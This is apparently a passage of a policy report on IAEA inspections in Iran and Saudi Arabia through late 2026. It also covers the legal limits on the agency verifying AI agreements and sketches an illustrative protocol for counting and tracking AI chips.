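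On 28 February 2026, with talks under way, the United States and Israel struck again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war in June. Grossi wanted the permanent settlement to include "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes him as working out the details of resuming inspections. Iran was already denying that it had promised anything new, according to *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

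The return has not happened. In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out visits to the damaged facilities until a "protocol" for inspections in wartime conditions was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). He meant new procedures for bombed sites, not the Model Additional Protocol.

As of mid-November 2026, inspectors had not entered those sites or checked Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. The agency puts the stock at 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and Grossi has said it could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September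 2026, but its Russian fuel is of much less concern.

Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, which Iran told the agency about in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the Israeli strikes began. The agency does not know exactly where the facility is or whether it contains nuclear material. Even the protocol's right to visit undeclared places would be hard to use without a location. If Iran had been following the early-reporting rule, the agency would have received the plans before construction started.

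Iran has a real security argument, because its plants have been bombed twice and it has reason to worry about who might learn what inspectors find there. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Its envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). But Iran's agreement with the agency makes no exception for bombed facilities, and leaving the uranium unchecked gives its enemies another reason to suspect that it is seeking nuclear weapons.

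On 7 December Eslami said that the agency had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

Ratifying the protocol would probably not have prevented any of this. If Iran is willing to obstruct inspections under an agreement that has bound it for more than 50 years, it could have obstructed them under a ratified protocol too. But ratification would change the meaning of a refusal. In 2021 Iran could present its decision as the end of a voluntary measure, and other governments had to argue about whether it mattered. Today Iran has to explain why it is not carrying out a binding agreement, and it still professes a "firm commitment" to resume when conditions allow.

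The 2026 offer was for another voluntary period, and the two earlier ones lasted 26 and 61 months. A third could still be valuable, because inspectors could use it to rebuild their knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, and some of what they learned would remain useful afterwards, as the samples from 2019 and 2020 did. But a government that made lasting concessions in return would be getting access that Iran could again withdraw in the next crisis.

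### Saudi Arabia negotiates something narrower

The United States needs an agreement with a country under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. It signed a 30-year agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, notes that partners in most such agreements are expected to adopt the protocol. Saudi Arabia instead accepted a special safeguards arrangement for the facilities covered by the deal.

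The deal could also lead to uranium enrichment in the kingdom, if a two-year joint study finds it commercially worthwhile. The missing protocol therefore matters more than it would for a country buying only reactors, because people who learn to run a declared enrichment plant could use that knowledge in a secret one. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

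Grossi was supportive from early on. In September he called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said the agency's powers over enrichment, uranium conversion and reprocessing would be "very, very similar" to it (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). By 18 November the agency had received the safeguards text for its Board to approve, and Grossi described the outcome as "very satisfactory". According to passages published in the Jerusalem Post, inspectors could go to any place on a "covered site" with two hours' notice if they were already on one, and with 24 hours' notice otherwise. Enrichment and reprocessing could take place only on covered sites.

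| Place or method | Comprehensive agreement alone | Saudi arrangement | Additional protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a site under the American deal | Strategic points only | 2 or 24 hours' notice | 2 or 24 hours' notice |
| Other declared nuclear sites | Strategic points only | Strategic points only | 2 or 24 hours' notice |
| Centrifuge research elsewhere, without uranium | No routine access | No routine access | Access to resolve a question |
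| Uranium mines and mills | No routine access | No routine access | 24 hours' notice |
| Undeclared locations | Special inspection | Special inspection | 24 hours' notice, to resolve a question |

Saudi Arabia would accept the protocol's own notice periods on covered sites, which would give inspectors the access they lacked at Tuwaitha. But Iraq's enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya was not on a declared site, and the Saudi arrangement would give inspectors no new way into a place like that. Because the arrangement would allow enrichment only on covered sites, a secret plant would be a violation, but this rule would not help inspectors find it.

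The arrangement could also leave out ordinary declared facilities. AGSI points out that the extra provisions would not cover future Saudi plants outside the American deal. If Saudi Arabia bought a reactor from another country, inspectors at that reactor might have only the powers in the comprehensive agreement.

### The case against the deal, and the reply

The Arms Control Association focuses on these gaps in a November 2026 brief urging senators to reject the deal. It is particularly concerned that Saudi Arabia could develop centrifuges without using uranium and never have to show inspectors the work. It also objects that the arrangement does not allow wide-area environmental sampling, but this objection is weaker because even an additional protocol allows such sampling only with the Board's prior approval.

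The association also worries about the precedent. The United States championed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rule that a buyer of enrichment technology should have a protocol or a comparable regional arrangement, and in 2020 Trump urged all countries to adopt the protocol as a "universal nonproliferation standard". Saudi Arabia has neither a protocol nor such an arrangement. If the United States makes an exception for a friend, other suppliers may do the same for theirs. The association adds that Iran will not accept the protocol and a halt to enrichment while its rival faces lighter terms. Iran already had many reasons of its own to refuse, but the Saudi deal gives its negotiators a good argument.

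Supporters of the deal can answer that it should be compared with what Saudi Arabia would otherwise accept. Saudi Arabia has no legal duty to sign a protocol, and another supplier might sell it reactors without asking for extra inspections. The agreement would also give the United States some influence over the Saudi programme for decades. Asked about the risk of an arms race, a White House official said the deal would benefit American industry and cited Trump's assurance that it was for civilian purposes only (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*), but that assurance does not address what inspectors could see.

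Grossi's approval is better evidence, because he knows what his inspectors need. But he was judging "the specific agreement we have", and he acknowledged that the protocol provides more access. He is also running to be UN secretary-general, and the United States could veto him. His statements are evidence that the arrangement improves on the comprehensive agreement at the sites it covers, but not that it is an adequate substitute for a protocol. His claim that the two are very similar is true only where inspectors already know there is something to see.

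How much the United States gave up by accepting a substitute from Saudi Arabia depends on whether it could have got more. It had obtained a protocol from the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and Saudi Arabia wanted American technology and the prospect of enrichment. But Saudi Arabia could point to other suppliers. Once the substitute is in place, the next buyer can ask for the same terms, and American negotiators will find it harder to argue that the protocol is indispensable.

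### Congress and the Saudi deal

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of exception. A law passed for the 2020 budget year bars the president from submitting a nuclear cooperation agreement with a country that has not implemented a protocol, unless he first sends Congress a report justifying it. Trump submitted the Saudi agreement in the summer of 2026. AGSI dates the submission to 24 July, while *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) places it in August and describes a 90-day review period.

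The agreement can take effect without Congress's approval once the review period ends, unless both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced such a resolution in October. Markey called the deal "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East". According to Associated Press' *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Senate scheduled a vote for 8 December on whether to take up the resolution, and that vote needed only a simple majority. A week earlier, Zengerle had thought the resolution unlikely to win majorities in both houses.

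AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later in December. That may depend on more than Congress, because Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and from January they could use hearings and budgets to slow the deal or press for stricter terms.

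## Could the IAEA accept an AI verification role under its present Statute?

The IAEA could probably agree to verify a ban on using AI to design nuclear weapons, but it probably could not agree to verify limits on AI training in general, even if every state concerned asked it to. Neither the Board nor any court has ruled on either task, so these are inferences from the wording of the Statute, two opinions of the International Court of Justice, and the special tasks that governments have offered the agency since 1996.

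A state can agree to let inspectors into almost any building it controls, but the IAEA can act only within the powers its members gave it. The Model Additional Protocol did not have this problem, because uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and fuel-cycle research all plainly concern atomic energy. On its face, a data centre that trains AI models does not concern atomic energy, so the IAEA's present powers may not cover inspecting one.

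### What the Statute provides

Under Article II, the agency's objective is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The agency must also ensure, so far as it can, that the assistance it provides or supervises does not further any military purpose. Article III lists the agency's functions, and paragraph A.5 gives three grounds for applying safeguards.

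| What the safeguards cover | Who must ask for them | Limit to atomic energy in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Materials, services, equipment, facilities and information that the agency supplies or supervises | Nobody | None stated |
| "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" | The parties to the arrangement | None stated |
| A single state's activities | That state | "in the field of atomic energy" |

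Read literally, this wording would allow two states that agreed to cap the size of AI training runs to ask the IAEA to check their "bilateral arrangement". Oddly, it would not allow a state acting alone to ask for checks on the same data centres, because running them is not an activity in the field of atomic energy.

The IAEA's authority to safeguard equipment it supplies is a narrower basis for AI verification. If the agency gave a state computers for a nuclear research project, it could apply safeguards to make sure the state did not put them to military use. A government could not make its commercial data centres subject to these safeguards by lending them to the agency, because Article X covers only equipment that may help fulfil the agency's objectives.

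### The case for a broad reading

A lawyer arguing for an AI role would start with the Statute's reference to "any" arrangement between states. The drafters limited a single state's request to atomic energy, and they could have limited these arrangements in the same way. Article XII also helps, because it gives inspectors access to "all places and data" that their task requires and lets them check compliance with "any other conditions prescribed in the agreement" as well as the ban on military use. Article XX, which contains the Statute's definitions, does not define safeguards.

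The agency's work has also grown since 1956. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025) describes the guidance, training and peer reviews the agency now offers on protecting nuclear plants and material from criminals. Article III of the Statute doesn't mention theft or sabotage. Most inspections now rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came more than a decade after the Statute.

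The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) provides a legal basis for some growth of this kind. After attacks on UN staff, the General Assembly asked whether the organisation could claim compensation from the government responsible. The UN Charter does not mention such a power, so the Court reasoned from the work the UN has to do. The UN sends people on dangerous missions, and they cannot act independently if they must rely on their own governments for protection. The UN therefore has to be able to protect them, including by claiming compensation on their behalf. The Court concluded that the UN has this power "by necessary implication", because it is essential to the organisation's duties.

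The opinion also says that an organisation's rights depend on its purposes and functions as "developed in practice". On this view, the IAEA's mandate can develop without governments amending the Statute each time they give it a new task.

But an implied power has to serve a duty the organisation already has. The IAEA could rely on an implied power to examine a computer at an enrichment plant, since the computer's records may show what the plant has produced. Checking the size of a commercial training run seems unlikely to help the agency perform any duty it has now.

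### The case for a narrow reading

The text around the phrase "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" in Article III.A.5 all concerns atomic energy. Article III.A.6 uses almost the same phrase to let the agency apply its health and safety standards, and it could hardly cover an arrangement unrelated to atomic energy, such as one on the safety of fishing boats. Reading A.5 literally would also let a state avoid the rule that its own requests must concern atomic energy, simply by signing a short agreement with another state.

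The Statute defines "source material" as uranium, thorium and "such other material" as the Board may determine. A court would very probably read that last phrase in light of the list before it and limit it to similar materials. That would exclude AI chips, although the phrase alone would let the Board include them.

The most direct answer to the argument from consent is Article III.D, which requires the agency's agreements with states to be "in accordance with the provisions of the Statute". A state and the agency can therefore agree on how the agency will use its powers, but they cannot create a power that the Statute leaves out.

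The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) supports this reading. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. A UN agency may ask the Court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The Court declined to answer because the question, though legal, fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities.

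The Court reasoned that the WHO may study the effects of a nuclear explosion and prepare to deal with the casualties, but this work is the same whether or not the attack was lawful. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, one of which is to take "all necessary action" to attain its objective. The Court held that even that function did not connect the organisation closely enough with the legality of weapons.

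The Court based this on the "principle of speciality". Unlike states, international organisations do not have general competence. Their members give them powers to pursue particular common interests, and those interests limit the powers. The Court added that a majority vote cannot authorise an act outside an organisation's powers, even if the assembly follows its procedures correctly.

Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning about the WHO, the IAEA could not acquire authority over AI just because AI could affect nuclear safety or proliferation. A capable model might help a government improve its centrifuges, or help a hacker attack a reactor. The WHO had a similar link to nuclear weapons, since a nuclear war would do enormous damage to health. The Court thought the idea of a specialised agency would lose nearly all meaning if an agency could take up the legality of a weapon merely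 because the weapon affected its objectives.

The comparison is not exact, because part of the Court's reasoning concerned the WHO's place among the UN's specialised agencies, which must leave disarmament to the UN itself. The IAEA is not a specialised agency. It reports to the Security Council where appropriate, and Article III.B.1 requires it to follow UN policies on "safeguarded worldwide disarmament", a phrase still in the IAEA (2026) reprint of the Statute. These differences make it easier for the agency to take on arms control. But the clause concerns how the agency carries out its functions and does not add AI to them.

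Supporters of an AI role could also argue that the WHO case was different because the WHO wanted an opinion on the conduct of every state, while an AI agreement would open only the governments that signed it to inspection. Countries that did not sign could still have to help pay for AI verification, because under Article XIV members share the expense of safeguards on bilateral and multilateral arrangements, apart from whatever the parties reimburse.

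For AI in general, the narrow reading is more convincing. Later practice could weaken that reading if it showed that members agreed on a wider meaning. The Court did not accept the WHO's own resolution as evidence of such agreement, partly because some members had opposed it. A divided vote in the Board would probably be weak evidence too, although many years of AI work without objection from any member might be stronger.

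### Surplus weapons material: the Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative is probably the furthest that governments have stretched the agency's nuclear role by agreement. Russia proposed it, and it began on 17 September 1996, when Hans Blix met the American and Russian ministers responsible, according to an official statement published by the Acronym Institute. The three parties wanted inspectors to confirm that plutonium and highly enriched uranium from surplus weapons never returned to military use.

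Unlike material under ordinary safeguards, this material came from weapons, and some of it was still in classified forms. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout its six years, describes four possible levels of ambition in *The Trilateral Initiative*, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from when they left their missiles. The parties agreed to accept classified items without trying to prove that any of them was part of a warhead.

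Inspectors could not see the raw measurements, which might have revealed how to build a bomb. So the experts designed equipment that would measure each container behind an "information barrier" and show only a green or red light. The equipment tested whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether the amount exceeded an agreed minimum (Mayhew, *Verification Is Possible*, 2021).

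Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, says a model agreement was negotiated between 1999 and 2001. It drew on INFCIRC/153 but differed from the voluntary-offer agreements, which let a state withdraw material at will. The United States, for example, could at any time have taken back the ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium it had placed under safeguards in 1993. Under the model agreement, a state could not do this, and monitoring would continue indefinitely unless the material met agreed conditions, such as having been diluted until it was no longer usable.

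Mayhew finds the legal basis in paragraph A.5. The VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that a panel also agreed that the initiative had demonstrated the agency's authority. The panel included Rockwood and Shea, who had both worked on the initiative. No agreement based on the model ever took effect, and the parties closed the project in 2002 after the Bush and Putin administrations lost interest. Still, the two largest nuclear powers and the Secretariat had spent six years on the assumption that the Statute allowed the work.

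Specialists still generally accept that assumption. In *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, Rockwood and Shea (2015) propose a similar arrangement for any nuclear-armed state, inside or outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Chalmers (2015) reads the Statute as a broad mandate that depends on a request from the parties or a Security Council resolution. In *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Hibbs (2024) agrees that member states could authorise a role in disarmament, but thinks they might decide against it because of the politics and the cost.

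The Trilateral Initiative is good evidence that "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" can include military material and go beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors would have measured plutonium, so the initiative is not evidence that an arrangement can leave out nuclear matters altogether.

### Computer models and the Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 came closer to AI because part of it regulated software. Section T barred Iran from designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also covered certain detonation systems, the diagnostic equipment for testing them, and neutron sources set off by explosives, although a commission of the parties could approve some of this equipment for other purposes. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) notes that the section had no expiry date. Albright (2017),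 in a memo written with critics of the deal, credits Section T with closing a loophole in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not explicitly ban such development work.

An engineer can run a simulation like this in an office with no uranium in the building. Section T is therefore the closest precedent for asking the IAEA to verify a rule about computing, but the parties disagreed over whether they had given the agency that task.

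Section T of the Iran nuclear deal does not mention the IAEA or explain how anyone should verify it, according to The Algemeiner's *Head of UN Watchdog Highlights Serious Gap in Iran Nuclear Deal Verification*. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, said "our tools are limited". He explained that Iran had promised declarations, safeguards or access in other parts of the deal, but he saw no such promise in Section T. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, went further, telling the Tass news agency that the IAEA had no authority to clarify the section, according to Iran News Daily's *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA's Section T*.

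Blanc (2017) argues in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that the IAEA had clear authority to monitor that section. The deal, Security Council Resolution 2231 and a resolution of the agency's Board had all instructed it to monitor Iran's nuclear commitments under the deal. In its August 2017 report, the agency listed Section T among the parts it was monitoring. It reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its powers under the additional protocol. For the rest, Blanc thought it could use the deal's separate procedure for demanding access.

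He has the better legal argument, because the Board had accepted a general instruction to monitor the deal, and one section's silence does not cancel it. Russia's objection reflected a long-standing worry that the agency would expand into disarmament. But Russia itself had proposed the Trilateral Initiative, so it can hardly have believed that the Statute forbids all disarmament work.

Amano's practical complaint was more serious. The agency's technical managers wanted Iran to declare its past work and any equipment that Section T now prohibited, because without a declaration inspectors had to wait for evidence that pointed to a particular place. The managers also wanted agreed technical specifications for suspicious equipment, but Blanc objected that such a list might in effect permit anything just below the thresholds. When Blanc wrote, in October 2017, no case had arisen that the protocol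 could not handle, so nobody had tested the disputed part of the mandate.

### What the agency does with AI now

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) reports on a workshop that the safeguards department held in Vienna in January 2025 with 30 outside experts. The department already uses AI to pick out relevant published information and review surveillance footage. Participants suggested also using AI to detect unexpected movements of nuclear material, search large collections of documents and predict when cameras will fail. Staff keep control of the results, and AI may not recommend safeguards conclusions.

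These uses fit easily within the existing mandate, because safeguards agreements require the agency to "take full account of technological developments". The department also monitors AI as a possible danger, since a state might use it to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

Nilsson considers how AI could affect the protection of nuclear plants. An intruder might use false biometric data to get past an access check, or a hacker might compromise a plant's control system. She points to existing nuclear security treaties, which leave each state responsible for its own facilities. The IAEA can advise governments on these risks, but this advisory role gives it no right to inspect the companies that develop AI models.

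In all of this, AI is either a tool for nuclear work or a threat to it. Using AI to review surveillance footage gives the agency no authority over AI developers, just as using cameras gives it none over camera makers.

Nilsson also notes that nuclear reactors could supply the power that AI needs. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, safeguards would cover such a reactor's fuel. If the data centre stood within the boundary of the nuclear site and the state had an additional protocol, inspectors could enter it at short notice to look for undeclared nuclear activity, but they would have no right to ask what models the computers were training.

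### Weapons design and general AI training

AI that a government uses to design a nuclear weapon is much more closely connected to the Statute. Chalmers uses a definition of weapons work that includes "associated computer simulations, modelling and calculations", and treats ending such work as a form of disarmament that the IAEA might verify. The agency has investigated former weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. The IAEA would still need a special agreement, because the protocol does not require states to declare weapons design.

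The table applies this reasoning to five possible tasks. The last column is inference, except for the agency's own use of AI, which is established practice.

| Task | Connection with atomic energy | Footing under the present Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to review footage from nuclear plants | Direct | Secure |
| Verifying a ban on simulating nuclear explosions, with or without AI | Direct, even without nuclear material | Fair, if the parties ask |
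| Testing whether a commercial AI model helps users design nuclear weapons | Partial, since the answers are nuclear but the model is not | Arguable |
| Verifying a limit on the compute used to train general AI models | Indirect | Weak |
| Verifying rules on AI in hiring or elections | None | Practically none |

Testing commercial models is the hardest case. Several governments might agree that AI companies must stop their models from giving useful help with nuclear bomb design, and ask the IAEA to check. It seems the agency could accept, since the rule concerns nuclear weapons and inspectors could test compliance by putting nuclear questions to the models. If they also wanted to examine training data or count chips, they would be moving from checking a nuclear rule to regulating AI, and a member state could reasonably object.

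Governments could not bring a general limit on compute within the IAEA's functions by declaring that it was meant to prevent nuclear proliferation, because the limit would apply equally to a model for translating novels. Similarly, the WHO's question had a health purpose but still fell outside that organisation's functions.

A nuclear mandate would not give the agency the necessary staff either. According to Chalmers, only one member of the team that checked South Africa's dismantled programme had expertise in nuclear weapons, though two Russian specialists joined later. All three have since left. The agency would need people who understood both weapons and AI to verify a ban on AI-assisted weapons design, and it would have to protect the weapons secrets they learned.

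### Who would settle the question?

The Board would decide first, because it approves the agency's verification agreements. It decides by a simple majority of members present and voting, except when setting the budget, which takes two-thirds. A member that thought the Board had exceeded the Statute could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under Article XVII if negotiation failed.

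The Board or the General Conference could instead ask the Court for an advisory opinion in advance, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation. They may ask only about legal questions within the scope of the agency's activities, and the WHO's request failed on a similar condition. The Court would therefore have to consider whether AI verification falls within that scope before answering, and a refusal on that ground would effectively settle the matter.

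Perhaps nobody would challenge an AI agreement in court. If the Board approved one and no member objected, inspections could run for years on a doubtful legal basis. But a government accused of breaking the rules could reply that the agency never had the power to make the agreement, and the dispute would then be about the Statute instead of what inspectors found in its data centres. The Secretariat had a similar concern in 1995 about stretching the safeguards agreements.

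A Security Council resolution would strengthen the agency's position, as one did in Iraq in 1991. The Council can bind states, but Article XVI requires only that the agency consider UN resolutions that relate to it, and does not provide for a resolution to enlarge the agency's functions. Any of the five permanent members could also veto the resolution, including the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies.

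### An amendment or a separate treaty

Amending the Statute would remove the doubt. The simplest amendment would add a function to Article III allowing the agency to verify agreements on AI at the request of the parties. A careful draft would also add an objective beyond atomic energy to Article II. It would add inspection rights suited to computing to Article XII, because the present ones mostly concern reactors and nuclear material, and it would define compute, or whatever else inspectors would count, in Article XX.

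Governments might also want to change how Board seats are allocated. Article VI reserves ten seats for the members most advanced in "the technology of atomic energy". It also reserves a seat for the most advanced member in any of eight regions that has none of those ten. A country with a large AI industry but little nuclear technology has no special claim to these seats. Reopening Article VI would be risky, because members have left an earlier change to it unfinished since 1999.

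Two-thirds of the IAEA's members must accept any amendment to the Statute. Even if an amendment added AI verification to the agency's functions, each state would still have to sign an agreement before it was obliged to admit AI inspectors. Governments would therefore face a long ratification campaign before the IAEA had a secure mandate for the first voluntary protocol.

A separate AI treaty could take effect among a smaller group of countries and name the IAEA as its verifier, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1968. But the treaty would bind only its parties, so the IAEA would have to accept the role itself. Its Board would need to approve agreements with the states concerned, as it did after 1970. The treaty would also have to specify who pays. When that problem arose in the Trilateral Initiative, the Director General set out five options, including a voluntary fund and several ways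 of sharing the cost among members. Mayhew cites an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for that project alone.

A treaty among some of the IAEA's members also could not rewrite the Statute for the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the agency more nuclear work, which already lay within its purpose. A treaty on AI-assisted nuclear weapons design could probably do the same. A treaty on general AI training would face the same objection as a protocol, unless its parties also amended the Statute or nearly every IAEA member accepted that the Statute already allowed the work. Otherwise, its drafters would have to assign the general rules to another body and could ask the IAEA to verify only the part about nuclear weapons.

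## What would an opt-in AI protocol need, and would the states that matter join?

An opt-in AI protocol would need a rule to check, a reliable count of AI chips, and the participation of both the United States and China. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, but these steps fall far short of inspections.

### Proposals for checking AI rules

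In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes two institutions modelled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced models, check that countries and companies complied, and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of joint testing by national AI safety institutes, with trial inspections of data centres as the last stage.

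The United States has since undone some of that groundwork. An executive order of January 2025 revoked earlier federal AI safety requirements, and the country withdrew from joint testing with other governments' institutes (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into two tasks: confirming that a state's declarations about its uses of AI chips are accurate, and confirming that it has no undeclared uses. Nuclear inspectors call these correctness and completeness. The paper describes six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national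 intelligence.

Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually verify compliance on its own. For now, a determined state could probably evade the technical methods, because engineers have not yet built many of the devices or tested them against attack. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but how well they work would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

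Simple physical checks could also start soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras without new technology, if governments let them in. They would track chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

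Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail. She rates a database of published information on AI as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reports by companies as moderately feasible. Itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre rate low, because only a central body with the power to demand them could get them.

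None of these works tries to draft a protocol to an existing agency's agreements. Belfield designs new institutions, the two verification studies deal mainly with techniques, and Krawec does not cover the IAEA's legal agreements. She comes closest when she suggests that a research initiative on verification could start inside an existing organisation, such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI.

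Rost argues that because the Additional Protocol is voluntary, the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections, which is a reason to doubt the opt-in route altogether. The problem could be worse for AI. Inspections in Japan are just as useful when Egypt stays out of the nuclear protocol, but if the United States or China stayed out of an AI protocol, other countries might see little point in restraining themselves.

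### No treaty to build on

The 1997 protocol could be fairly short because it supplemented agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty already required. No comparable treaty covers AI, and governments have only begun to discuss the subject together. The first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

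Without such a treaty, inspectors would have no violation to look for. The 1997 protocol helped inspectors check a promise states had already made. A state that signed only an AI inspection protocol could report a very large training run without breaking any rule.

The Additional Protocol also takes many of its legal rules, such as how long it lasts, from the safeguards agreements. An AI protocol would need its own rules, including on who pays and who decides whether a state has broken it.

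A base agreement is most valuable when a state stops applying the protocol added to it. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021 but remained bound by its comprehensive agreement, so the Board could still find it in non-compliance four years later. If an AI protocol had no base agreement, a government that left it would have no remaining duty to explain its actions.

Nuclear inspections began without a universal treaty, under agreements covering specific items. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Similarly, a government could open a few named data centres to inspectors, who could gain experience there.

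An agency can start work on that basis, but under an item-specific AI agreement, inspectors might confirm what three listed data centres were doing while an unlisted fourth trained the model that had raised concern. "Consent alone" also overstates how voluntary item-specific safeguards were, since states often accepted them because a supplier would not otherwise sell them a reactor.

A better starting point would be a voluntary agreement that requires every state that joins to declare all its large data centres.

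### An illustrative protocol

The outline below is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It assumes members have agreed that a developer must notify an inspection body before training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that independent experts must test the model before its release. Belfield describes that figure as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024. The inspection body would probably not be the IAEA, whose Statute is a weak basis for general AI rules.

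The rule determines how many chips inspectors have to keep track of. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can manage during training. Then:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A cluster of 100,000 such chips could finish the job in 29 days. A data centre with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months, but twenty such centres working together would also take 29 days if the links between them caused no delay. Inspectors who looked only at giant data centres could therefore miss a violation.

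| Subject | 1997 protocol | Illustrative AI protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying duty | Comes from the safeguards agreement (Article 1) | The protocol contains the rule on notice and testing |
| Sites | Description of every building on a nuclear site, updated yearly (Articles 2 and 3) | Owner, operator and chip count of every data centre with over 1,000 AI chips, updated quarterly |
| Manufacture and trade | Scale of manufacture, and quarterly reports on exports of listed equipment (Article 2 and both annexes) | Production, exports, imports and disposal of AI chips, by serial number |
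| Access | Selective visits on nuclear sites; at most other places, a question or inconsistency (Articles 4 and 5) | The same grounds, plus continuous records of what chips are doing |
| Secrets | Managed access (Article 7) and a confidentiality regime (Article 15) | The same, plus automated tests that reveal only a result |
| Lists | The Board amends them, with effect after four months (Article 16) | Experts revise them yearly unless a majority of the board objects |
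| Start | State by state, with provisional application (Article 17) | Declarations state by state; the testing rule once the United States and China have both joined |
| Withdrawal | No separate clause | Twelve months' notice, with inspections continuing throughout |

The chip records would resemble the bookkeeping in INFCIRC/153 more than anything in the 1997 protocol. Inspectors would add up the chips a state had made or imported, subtract those it had exported or scrapped, and compare the result with their own count. If a state had received 200,000 H100s and inspectors found 185,000, it would have to account for the missing 15,000, because chips, unlike uranium, can be counted exactly. Those 15,000 chips could complete an unreported training run in a little over six months.

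Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of the six is from mainland China, so covering China would require reports from Chinese chipmakers too. New chips could also help confirm their own location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which takes longer to arrive if someone has moved the chip far away. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply.

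Ownership complicates the declarations, because a data centre may be in one country, belong to a company from another and train models for a customer in a third. The 1997 protocol already covers some research abroad. An AI protocol could require reports from both the host country and the owner's home country, so that inspectors could compare them.

### What inspectors could see in a data centre

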